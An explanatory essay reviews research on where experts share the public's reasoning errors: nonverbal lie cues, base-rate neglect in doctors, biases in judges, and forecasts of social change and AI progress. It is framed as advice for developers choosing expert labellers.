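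Institutions have adopted the popular belief too. The US Transportation Security Administration trained airport officers to watch for signs of nervousness, such as avoiding eye contact. *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* (Denault, 2020) describes a Canadian judge who in 2019 gave little weight to a man's testimony partly because the man had coughed, fidgeted and scratched his neck. Canadian courts generally do not admit expert evidence on credibility, because the Supreme Court considers the subject to be within the ordinary experience of judges and juries. If judges or jurors hold a false belief about liars, this rule makes it less likely that an expert will correct it.

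### How liars actually behave

Researchers can test these beliefs by asking some people to lie and others to tell the truth, then comparing their behaviour. Vrij and Fisher cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in which liars and truth tellers had similar gaze patterns. Liars moved less than truth tellers, the opposite of what many people expect.

The popular belief contains some truth, because liars often feel more nervous. In two experiments on a ferry, participants who smuggled an object on board reported feeling considerably more nervous than those who did not. Observers who watched videos of the passengers tended to judge that the nervous-looking ones were smugglers. In the second experiment, though, the smugglers looked less nervous than the innocent passengers, and the observers were right only 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

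Vrij and Fisher offer two explanations. Liars do not assume they will be believed, so they try to suppress signs of nerves, while honest people make less effort to control how they look. Lying can also be mentally demanding, and people tend to move less when they concentrate hard. An honest person, on the other hand, may be afraid of not being believed. An interviewer who accuses an honest person of lying can make them nervous, and may then mistake the nervousness for a sign of guilt.

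In the meta-analysis, liars seemed somewhat more tense than truth-tellers, by 0.27 standard deviations, so an observer can get some information from nervousness. But a difference that small leaves the two groups mostly overlapping, and it is unclear what observers were responding to when they judged someone to be tense.

Because these cues are so weak, most people are poor at detecting lies. Observers classified 52% of speakers correctly when they could only see them, 63% when they could only hear them, and 56% when they could do both, compared with 50% by chance. Seeing the speaker as well as hearing them therefore made people less accurate on average, as one would expect if they were watching for the wrong things. Bogaard and colleagues conclude from earlier research that trained police officers also perform at around chance level, and Vrij and Fisher describe differences in ability between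 individuals as minute.

### Whether the stakes in the laboratory are too low

Some practitioners object that these experiments are weak evidence about police work, because volunteers who lie on instruction have little to lose. Fear may make people look away when they lie with more at stake.

This is a reasonable worry, and researchers have tested it in two ways. One meta-analysis compared low-stakes and high-stakes studies and found the same pattern of behaviour in both. Higher stakes probably make liars more nervous, but they make honest people more nervous too, because honest people also have more to lose if nobody believes them.

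The second test used recordings of police interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson, so the stakes were as high as the objection requires. The suspects again moved less when they lied, but their gaze was no different, so the results gave no support to the belief about gaze. Police officers who watched a selection of the recordings thought the suspects who told the truth looked more nervous than those who lied. Nobody had told the suspects when to lie, so the reference answers are less certain than in a laboratory.

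The belief seems to do practical harm. Before watching the same recordings, officers listed the cues they used. The more cues they named from an influential interrogation manual, such as averted gaze and shifts in posture, the worse they distinguished lies from truth. Weaker judges may just prefer the manual's cues, but in a separate experiment, researchers taught its visual cues to half the observers, and they did worse than the untrained half.

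### Cues and training that help

Paying attention to what people say seems to work better. Liars tend to tell less coherent and less plausible stories, contradict themselves more often, and give fewer details about places, times and sensations. Psychologists have turned such features into checklists for assessing statements. Bogaard and colleagues put the average accuracy of two of these checklists at around 70%, well above chance.

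Vrij and Fisher cite a meta-analysis in which training in verbal cues had a medium effect on accuracy and training in nonverbal cues only a small one. In most of the verbal training studies, though, people read transcripts and could not see the speaker. Bogaard and colleagues therefore leave open whether an officer facing a suspect could follow advice to ignore the suspect's behaviour. A developer who wants labels for recorded interviews can more easily avoid this problem by giving the labellers only transcripts.

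People also hold more accurate beliefs about speech than about body language. Bogaard and colleagues asked their officers and students about 28 features of a statement and compared most of the answers with published research. Thirteen of the features were useful for detecting lies, not counting some from a method that the researchers analysed separately. As a group, the officers were right about eight of the thirteen and the students about five. Both groups knew, for example, that liars contradict themselves more, but only the officers knew that liars give fewer details about time and place.

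But both groups overlooked valid cues. Of the thirteen features, the students as a group saw no relationship to lying in seven, and the officers saw none in four. Each group also got the direction of one cue wrong. Students thought that liars give longer statements, and officers thought that liars more often admit to gaps in memory.

The officers' advantage disappears when we compare individual scores. The average officer answered 38% of the questions about the thirteen useful features correctly, and the average student 40%. The group comparison left out "don't know" answers, which made up about 27% of officers' answers and 8% of students'. Officers who gave an opinion therefore tended to be better informed as a group, but a developer who hired an officer at random could not expect more correct answers than from a first-year student.

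## Reasoning errors that doctors and judges share with the public

Unlike officers who wrongly think that liars look away, the detective with the voice device had his facts right but ignored how rare liars were. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. The base rate is how common something is, regardless of the evidence in a particular case.

### A positive scan for an unlikely fracture

Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, put eight short scenarios to 142 surgeons who treat bones and joints. In one, a patient has wrist pain after a fall. From the examination, the surgeon puts the chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, at about 5%. A CT scan then shows a possible fracture. The scan has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it detects 85% of real fractures, and a specificity of 75%,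 meaning that it correctly clears 75% of patients who have none. Bayes' theorem gives

P(fracture | positive scan) = (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.0425 / 0.28 ≈ 0.15

Among 400 such patients, 20 have a fracture and the scan flags 17 of them. It also flags 95 of the 380 patients without a fracture, so only 17 of the 112 flagged patients have one.

The surgeons chose among four descriptions of how they would reason. Only 11% picked the one that put the chance of a fracture at around 15%, while 35% said they would rely mainly or entirely on the scan. The other 54% said they would combine the scan with their own impression, since a positive scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain. The study suggests that about a third of the surgeons would let a weak test override good reasons for doubt. It does not show that 89% would have got the number wrong, because the reason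 the 54% gave is true.

Neglecting the base rate can also make doctors underestimate disease. In another scenario, the surgeon is 99% sure that bone at an open fracture has died, but a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity comes back negative. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the bone is dead is still about 84%. Only 28% of the surgeons called that chance high, and half called it moderate.

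The surgeons did better when the scenario made the contrast obvious. Identical twins had knee scans with the same description, but one had hurt his knee playing soccer three days earlier, while the other had a desk job and pain that had grown worse over months. Half the surgeons answered that the two histories should lead to different diagnoses, and only two said the scans should be treated alike. Many surgeons therefore seem to understand the principle but don't reliably apply it to numbers. Years in practice had no detectable relationship with the scores.

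### The same wrong answer since 1978

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people will test positive, along with at most one sick person, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Johnson and Tubau (2015) recount in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* that 18% of the physicians gave this answer and 45% said 95%. The second group had apparently subtracted 5% from 100% and ignored how rare the disease was.

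Four decades later, in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) put almost the same question to 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors and about half still in training. Their version stated that the test detects every case, which the original had not. The median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found the same median answer among 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

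The doctors did not do noticeably better than other people. In a study that Johnson and Tubau describe, people given similar problems stated in probabilities were right 16% of the time. The American practitioners also agreed closely, with the middle half of their answers between 95% and 100%.

### Wrong starting points and wrong updating

Morgan and colleagues also described four patients and asked the practitioners how likely each was to have a certain disease, before any test and after a positive or negative result. The answers were too high for every patient. Morgan and colleagues summarize the overestimates as 2 to 10 times the true figures, although some were larger.

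A practitioner can arrive at too high an answer by starting too high or by making too much of the test. To separate the two, the researchers used odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A test result multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called its likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Dividing a practitioner's estimated odds after the test by their estimated odds before it shows how strong they thought the test was, whatever their starting estimate. The table compares the practitioners' median answers with the published evidence.

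| Suspected disease | Before testing: practitioners | Before testing: evidence | After a positive result: practitioners | After a positive result: evidence | Likelihood ratio: practitioners | Likelihood ratio: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 44 | 13–33 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
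| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 9 | 9 |

For the urinary infection, the practitioners judged the strength of the test correctly, but their initial estimate of the probability of infection was wrong. Someone who started at 1% and multiplied the odds by 9 would have reached about 8%, which is within the correct range.

For the heart patient, the practitioners started with too high a probability and also overrated the test, but overrating the test added more to their error. If they had kept their starting estimate of 10% and used the correct likelihood ratio, their final estimate would have been at most 23%. If they had started at 4.4%, the top of the correct range, and overrated the test as they did, it would have been 49%.

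Many practitioners also failed to lower their estimates after negative test results. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to a quarter or less, but the American practitioners' median estimate stayed at 5%. In Istanbul, the median estimate was 10% both before the mammogram, when the correct figure was about 0.2%, and after a negative result.

If a doctor starts with a false belief about how common a disease is, a table of disease rates could correct it. Morgan and colleagues think this error may be easier to fix than a mistake in how doctors update their beliefs on new evidence.

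The evidence that the practitioners were wrong is stronger for some questions than for others. The answer to the 1978 question follows from arithmetic, but the ranges for the four patients came from published studies that a panel of physicians reviewed and agreed on, so they are partly expert labels. The Istanbul study adapted its scenarios from the American ones, yet put the chance of pneumonia before testing at 5%, compared with 25–42% in the American study. The Istanbul doctors' median estimate of 20% was four times too high by the first figure but would have been too low by the second, although the two scenarios may have differed. The answer to the urinary scenario depends partly on how infection is defined, because doctors now distinguish bacteria without symptoms from an infection. For breast cancer, the gaps are so large that such choices could hardly explain them.

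### Counting people instead of using percentages

Psychologists have found that people solve these problems more often when the question gives counts of people, a format known as *natural frequencies*. In this version of the 1978 question, 1 in every 1,000 people has the disease and tests positive, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. Respondents then fill in how many of the people who test positive have the disease, as "__ out of __".

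According to Johnson and Tubau, 72% of people solved a version like this, compared with 18% of Casscells's physicians. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different and people given the new version were also told that the test detects every case. Another study compared the formats across many problems and found success rates near 50% with natural frequencies and 16% with probabilities.

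The format helps because the counts already contain the base rate. In the wrist scan example, 17 patients with fractures and 95 without them had positive scans, so a surgeon only needs to divide 17 by 112. Counts help little more than percentages do if they don't all come from one group of people. Johnson and Tubau also warn that results vary widely between studies and remain "rather unimpressive" overall. Pictures might help more. Ataç and colleagues cite a study in which 8% of estimates were successful when clinicians saw the test's sensitivity and specificity, and 73% when they saw a graph.

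None of these formats helps a doctor who starts with the wrong count. If she believes that 50 in every 1,000 women of a certain age have breast cancer, when the true figure is 2 or 3, her answer will be wrong even if she calculates correctly.

### Five biases in federal judges

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), the legal scholars Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common biases. According to an excerpt on the legal news site Above the Law, all five affected the judges, but they did better than laypeople on two, the inverse fallacy and framing.

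The detective with the voice device committed the *inverse fallacy*. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) describe a test for it in *Blinking on the Bench*. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by, and respondents estimate how likely it is that negligence caused the accident. Workers secure barrels negligently 1 time in 1,000. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. In 100,000 loadings, workers would be negligent 100 times and cause 90 accidents, while the other 99,900 loadings would produce 999 accidents. The probability of negligence is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%.

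About 40% of the judges correctly chose the range from 0 to 25%, and about 40% chose the range above 75%. Guthrie and colleagues call this performance admirable because fewer than 20% of doctors solved the nearly identical 1978 problem. But this comparison probably overstates the judges' advantage, because the doctors had to produce a number, while the judges only had to pick one of four ranges. If all the judges had guessed at random, about a quarter would have been right.

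Courts made the same mistake for over a century. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) explains that a traditional legal doctrine let a court infer negligence from an accident if negligence was likely to cause such accidents, without asking how often people are negligent. The American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of US law, eventually corrected the doctrine. The mistake is easy to make. The posted version of the review itself swaps two of the barrel figures, giving 1% as the rate of negligence and 1 in 1,000 as the rate of accidents without it. Those figures would make the answer about 90%, but the review gives 8.4%.

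*Framing* occurs when people respond differently to the same choice because it is described in terms of losses instead of gains. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, says that judges are "somewhat susceptible" to it. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that even bankruptcy judges, who are specialists, were more or less willing to approve the same plan for reorganizing a company depending on whether its description emphasized gains or losses. In a related experiment, judges reacted differently to a forensic match when they read that its probability was 0.1% than when they read the equivalent "1 in 1,000".

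*Anchoring* occurs when a number people have seen shifts their later estimate toward it. In a classic experiment that Guthrie describes, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

The judges read about an electrician who could no longer use his legs after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him, and decided how much the company should pay. Half of them first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. All but two rejected the request, since the injuries were obviously worth more. Yet the judges who had ruled on the request awarded $882,000 on average, while those who had not awarded $1,249,000. In similar studies, mock jurors awarded about $90,000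 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 when the lawyer asked for $500,000 in the same case.

*Hindsight bias* leads people to think that past events were more predictable than they were. The judges read about a prisoner who had appealed against a court's penalty for filing a groundless lawsuit. The researchers told each judge one of three outcomes, chosen at random: the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a milder one. They then asked which outcome had been the most likely. Of the judges told that the court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% said this was the most likely outcome, compared with 27.8% and 40.4% in the other two groups. Some difference would be reasonable, because a court's decision is evidence about how such courts think, but this shift seems large for one decision.

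In tests of *egocentric bias*, people usually rate themselves above average at skills such as driving. The researchers asked the judges how often higher courts had overturned their decisions, compared with the other judges in the room. About 88% placed themselves in the better half. Magistrate judges are rarely overturned, so ties might explain part of this result, but many of the judges were probably overrating themselves.

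### Proving an error without knowing the right answer

The doctors' error and the judges' error are proved in different ways. A doctor who answers 95% to the 1978 question is wrong because Bayes' theorem gives 2%, and anyone can check the calculation. Nobody can calculate the correct amount for a truck company to pay a man who lost the use of his legs. The $882,000 average may have been closer to a fair award than the $1,249,000 average, or both may have been far off.

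The experiment can still reveal an error, just as changing the case number on the detectives' clips could. The researchers randomly split the judges into two groups and gave both the same case, so if the $75,000 figure gives no information about the injuries, it should not have changed the awards.

This argument works only if the number is irrelevant. In a later experiment, a demand for $10 million at a failed settlement conference raised judges' average award from $808,000 to $2,210,000. The rules prohibit judges from using such a demand at trial, but it might still contain information about the case. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) removed this doubt by using dice, and Rachlinski and Wistrich report that even a dice roll affected German judges' sentences in a hypothetical case. In another experiment, judges fined a nightclub three times as much when its name, taken from its street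 address, was Club 11,866 instead of Club 58.

Legally irrelevant information can still be evidence of what happened. Guthrie describes an experiment with a man who burned himself when, he said, a gasoline can exploded. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable. Of the judges who also learned that the company had later sent its customers a letter warning of the danger, which the court had ruled inadmissible, 25% did. Mock jurors reacted similarly, with 9% and 27% finding the company liable. The law excludes such letters partly so that companies will not be afraid to fix hazards. But the letter is still some evidence that the company's cans could explode, so judges who were swayed by it broke a legal rule without necessarily reasoning badly.

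Anchoring could easily produce a shared error in expert labels. If a developer showed 20 judges the same case file containing an irrelevant number, their awards would tend to shift in the same direction, and the judges might agree more closely than they would without the number.

### Whether questionnaires exaggerate these errors

Judges and doctors may be more careful at work than in studies. Vidmar (2011) argues in *The Psychology of Trial Judging* that simulations may inflate the effects of bias, because judges in a real trial also weigh much other evidence and hear arguments from both sides. Some doctors may treat patients sensibly without being able to estimate the probability of a diagnosis. One of Morgan's participants said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

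This is a partial defence of the doctors, since prescribing antibiotics can be right even when pneumonia is only moderately likely. But 71% of the practitioners said they would also prescribe them for the man with a positive urine test and no symptoms, whose chance of infection was at most 8%. Parisien and colleagues expect surgeons to reason less well under the pressures of practice than they did in the survey.

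Some evidence from real courts is consistent with the experiments. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which sentencing recommendations based on incorrect information influenced judges as much as accurate ones did. In an experiment, judges who sentenced in months gave terms about 40% shorter than judges who sentenced in years. When Finland changed its unit from months to days, sentences fell by 25%, although other reforms took effect at the same time.

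Real cases do not always match laboratory findings, however. Pennsylvania judges who had recently sentenced someone for a very serious crime gave 25% shorter sentences for less serious crimes, whereas anchoring would predict longer ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and they cannot yet reliably predict when it will occur instead of anchoring.

Records of real decisions, such as which patients doctors test for a heart attack or which defendants judges release on bail, are less artificial than questionnaires but can be hard to interpret. One study found that Israeli parole judges granted about 69% of requests at the start of the day and fewer than 20% just before lunch. Hunger or fatigue could explain the drop, but other researchers pointed out that prisoners with lawyers, who were about twice as likely to succeed, tended to have their cases heard first.

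### Biases that judges resist

Judges do not share every bias with the public. In a 2016 study by Kahan and colleagues, members of the public read ambiguous laws in ways that matched their cultural and political outlook, while judges with different outlooks largely reached the same conclusions. The same judges disagreed along cultural lines about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, so their resistance to this bias seems to come from legal work rather than a general ability to set their views aside.

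Judges can resist hindsight too. In another experiment by Guthrie and colleagues, a police officer smelled what he thought was methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to issue a warrant to search it. Others decided whether to admit evidence from a warrantless search that had uncovered ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon. About 24% of the first group and 28% of the second said the officer had sufficient grounds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the judges thought through the rules because the law on searches is detailed, whereas the question about the appeal only required a prediction.

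Legal rules don't always protect judges from reasoning errors, though. In one experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, judges interpreted a medical marijuana law more generously for a defendant dying of bone cancer than for a 19-year-old with seizures. In another, federal judges responded strongly to whether a party to the case was a victim of war crimes or a war criminal, but not to the relevant precedent.

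Experience does not seem to help much either. Guthrie and colleagues gave 252 Florida judges three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the judges had to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 69% of the judges said 10. On average the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, about the same as students at the University of Michigan (1.18), and longer-serving judges did no better. Judges who said 10 cents expected 91% of their colleagues to solve the puzzle, compared with 65% among judges who got it right.

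The likely reason is that judges rarely find out when they are wrong. Higher courts review few of a judge's decisions, often years later, and defer to the judge on many questions. Guthrie and colleagues compare judges to emergency doctors, who seldom learn what happens to patients after sending them on.

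## Forecasts in which experts did no better than the public

Forecasting can give experts the feedback that judges and emergency doctors rarely get. An expert and a layperson answer the same question before anyone knows the answer, and the outcome later shows whether each was right. Researchers don't need a second expert to judge the answers, or anyone to lie on instruction, but they do need many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

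### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a detective gives a suspect an 80% chance of reoffending within two years. If the suspect does, the detective scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and otherwise (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%. Researchers add up or average the scores over many questions.

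Two people can get the same score by making different mistakes. For example, a detective might give two suspects an 80% and a 20% chance of reoffending, while a layperson gives them 20% and 80%. If both suspects reoffend, each forecaster has an average score of 0.34. Averaging their forecasts would give 50% for both suspects and improve the score to 0.25. If the layperson had given the same numbers as the detective, both would still have scored 0.34, but averaging would not have improved the score, and comparing their forecasts would have given no sign that the second was wrong.

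So a study can show that experts are no more accurate than the public without showing that the two groups share their errors.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He then spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

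*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) sums up earlier research as showing that experts often perform at chance level when they forecast specific political events. But the analysts who prompted Tetlock's work contradicted one another, so they can't all have been making the same mistake, and anyone who asked two of them would have had some warning that their forecasts might be wrong.

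Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the Brier score decided the winner. One group, the Good Judgment Project, relied on volunteers from around the world and found several ways to improve their forecasts. Researchers now call generalists with the best records "superforecasters". A developer could also use past records, by giving more weight to experts who have been right before.

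### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

Tetlock's questions were mostly about single events, whereas the Forecasting Collaborative asked social scientists to predict how American society would change, month by month, from May 2020 to April 2021. Each team received 39 months of past data and chose what to forecast from 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In the second, which began six months later with newer data, 120 teams submitted 546.

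To compare measures with different scales, the Collaborative divided each forecast's average error by the average error of a simple method on data from before the pandemic. The simple method predicted that each month would match the last. A score of 3 means that the forecast's average error was three times that of the simple method before the pandemic.

In the first tournament, 802 members of the American public saw the same data and answered the same questions as the social scientists, who were not significantly more accurate overall. The scientists did better on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of bias about gender and careers), but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. The estimated difference favoured the scientists on 11 of the 12 measures, so "no better than the public" may be slightly harsh. But most of these differences were small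 enough to be due to chance, and people would presumably expect more from a social scientist.

Simple statistics were also hard to beat. The Collaborative compared the scientists' forecasts with those from the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. The scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarization in the second tournament, the trend line had about half the scientists' error.

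The first tournament also provides some evidence of shared error. The average forecasts of the scientists and the public overlapped on six of the measures, and they were far from the actual results on all of those except life satisfaction. Both groups tended to start from the last few months of data, just before the pandemic caused unusual shifts. The scientists' errors were larger in the first six months than in the next six, when many of the measures began to return to their earlier levels. Like Dietrich and List's jurors, everyone had seen the same evidence, and it misled them in the same way. Individual teams' forecasts still varied a lot, even though the two groups erred in the same direction.

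Not all of these poor forecasts can fairly be called misconceptions. The Collaborative tentatively suggests that the murder of George Floyd soon after the first tournament began changed racial attitudes, and no theory of prejudice could have predicted that. Some measures were also rough, such as life satisfaction, which came from Twitter posts. But measurement error probably doesn't explain the poor results, because party support was among the hardest to forecast even though it had some of the best data, from national polls.

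### What the better forecasters had in common

Teams did better if a member had published research on the exact topic or if the team had entered forecasting tournaments before. Simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Apart from the choice of measure, everything the Collaborative recorded about the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

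Using past data also helped. In the first tournament, forecasts that used data beat the public's by a modest amount, but the roughly 42% that relied only on theory or intuition were not significantly better than the public's. Scientists therefore did worst when they relied only on their understanding of society, which is what a developer usually pays an expert for.

The pandemic was an unusually hard test, and the scientists might do better in normal times. They were more accurate in the second tournament, apparently because they had seen how the pandemic began. The public did not take part in that tournament, so the results don't show whether experts learned faster than anyone else.

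### Psychologists who judged the past no better than the future

Psychologists who spoke to journalists in 2020 often lacked the data and time that the teams in these tournaments had. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, began with 719 of their statements about how the pandemic would change people and society. According to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), the statements came from 213 scientists in 169 news articles. Many of the scientists were speaking outside their own field and relied on intuition or analogy.

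In spring 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists and 394 American laypeople whether various social and psychological measures would rise or fall, then checked the predictions after six months and a year. On average, the scientists did about as well as chance and no better than the laypeople. Those who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate on it.

Six months later, the researchers asked 270 scientists and 411 laypeople how the same measures *had* changed. The scientists were again near chance, a more surprising result than their poor forecasts. Living through a change in, say, trust between strangers does not reveal the average change across a country, so an expert who never sees the figures can be wrong about the past as well as the future.

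An average score near chance can arise with or without shared errors. If everyone gives the same answers to ten rise-or-fall questions and five are right, the average is 50% and everyone makes the same five errors. If everyone tosses a coin instead, the average is also about 50%, but people share errors only by luck. The averages in this study therefore show that experts and the public were equally accurate, but not that they erred in the same direction.

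The study found that the public wrongly expected psychological scientists to predict social change more accurately than politicians, nonscientists and most other kinds of scientist. People also preferred to follow psychological scientists' recommendations. A developer who hired psychologists to label forecasts of social change would make the same mistake. Psychologists might be better suited to other tasks. *When expert predictions fail* (2024) reports that social scientists predict the results of laboratory studies better than chance, and attributes their trouble outside the laboratory partly to theories that rarely specify how large an effect should be.

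### Better forecasts with the same error

Experts can also be more accurate than the public and still make the same error. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists.

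| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |

The experts' medians were closer on all four questions. But both groups expected far too few deaths and infections and overestimated the worldwide death rate among infected people. They erred in opposite directions only on the British death rate. The death count is the most reliable of the four outcomes, because the others depend on epidemiologists' estimates of how deadly the virus was.

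Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. For deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's contained it. A developer who compared the experts' forecast of deaths with the public's would have concluded that the experts were, if anything, too pessimistic.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI show a similar pattern. Experts were more accurate than other people, but most groups underestimated progress. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on standard tests over the next four years. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for mid-2022, and the actual score was 50.3%.

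Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares forecasts that several groups made in 2022, when they already knew about the first surprise. A year later, the best system scored 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, a collection of exams from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. AI experts from another tournament came next, then that tournament's superforecasters, and last the forecasters Steinhardt had originally commissioned on the platform Hypermind. The experts' rank is tentative because their forecasts were for 2024, and Steinhardt had to judge them by progress as of 2023.

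The groups did not all make the same error in this second round. Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, while the Hypermind forecasters were far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse, because those he had talked to informally underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He suggests that formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, made experts more careful.

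The other tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, allows a fuller comparison, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters have nearly identical overall accuracy, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Their errors differed in size from one subject to another:

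- On four questions about AI, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.
- On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50.

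On these questions, experts and the public were equally accurate overall, but they also erred in the same direction. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, as it would be if many errors were independent, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. For a developer checking a panel of experts, a trend line may be more useful than a second panel.

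Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

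Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecast was still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He says his early forecasts missed because he assumed that progress might fall back to its slower pace from before 2024, and because he measured gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If other forecasters also measure gains this way, it would be a reasoning error that experts share with the public, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

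Some people instead overestimated progress. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

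The outcomes of these AI questions are related. If progress speeds up, scores on many benchmarks and company revenues tend to exceed expectations together, so many forecasts that were too low may reflect only one or two mistaken assumptions. The shared error is still serious for anyone who relied on the forecasts, but these misses are weaker evidence that AI experts are generally poor forecasters than the same number of independent misses would be.

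A good short-term record also does not yet show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check such estimates. They also describe two large surveys of AI experts, a year apart, in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. New evidence may have justified the change, but a developer using the first survey as a reference answer would have had to replace it within a year.

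## How to test whether an expert's labels can be trusted

Professionals do not all share the public's errors. Dutch police officers named averted gaze less often than students did, and judges who showed hindsight bias about an appeal did not show it when they applied the rules on searches. A developer therefore cannot tell from labellers' profession whether their labels are sound, and has to test the labellers themselves.

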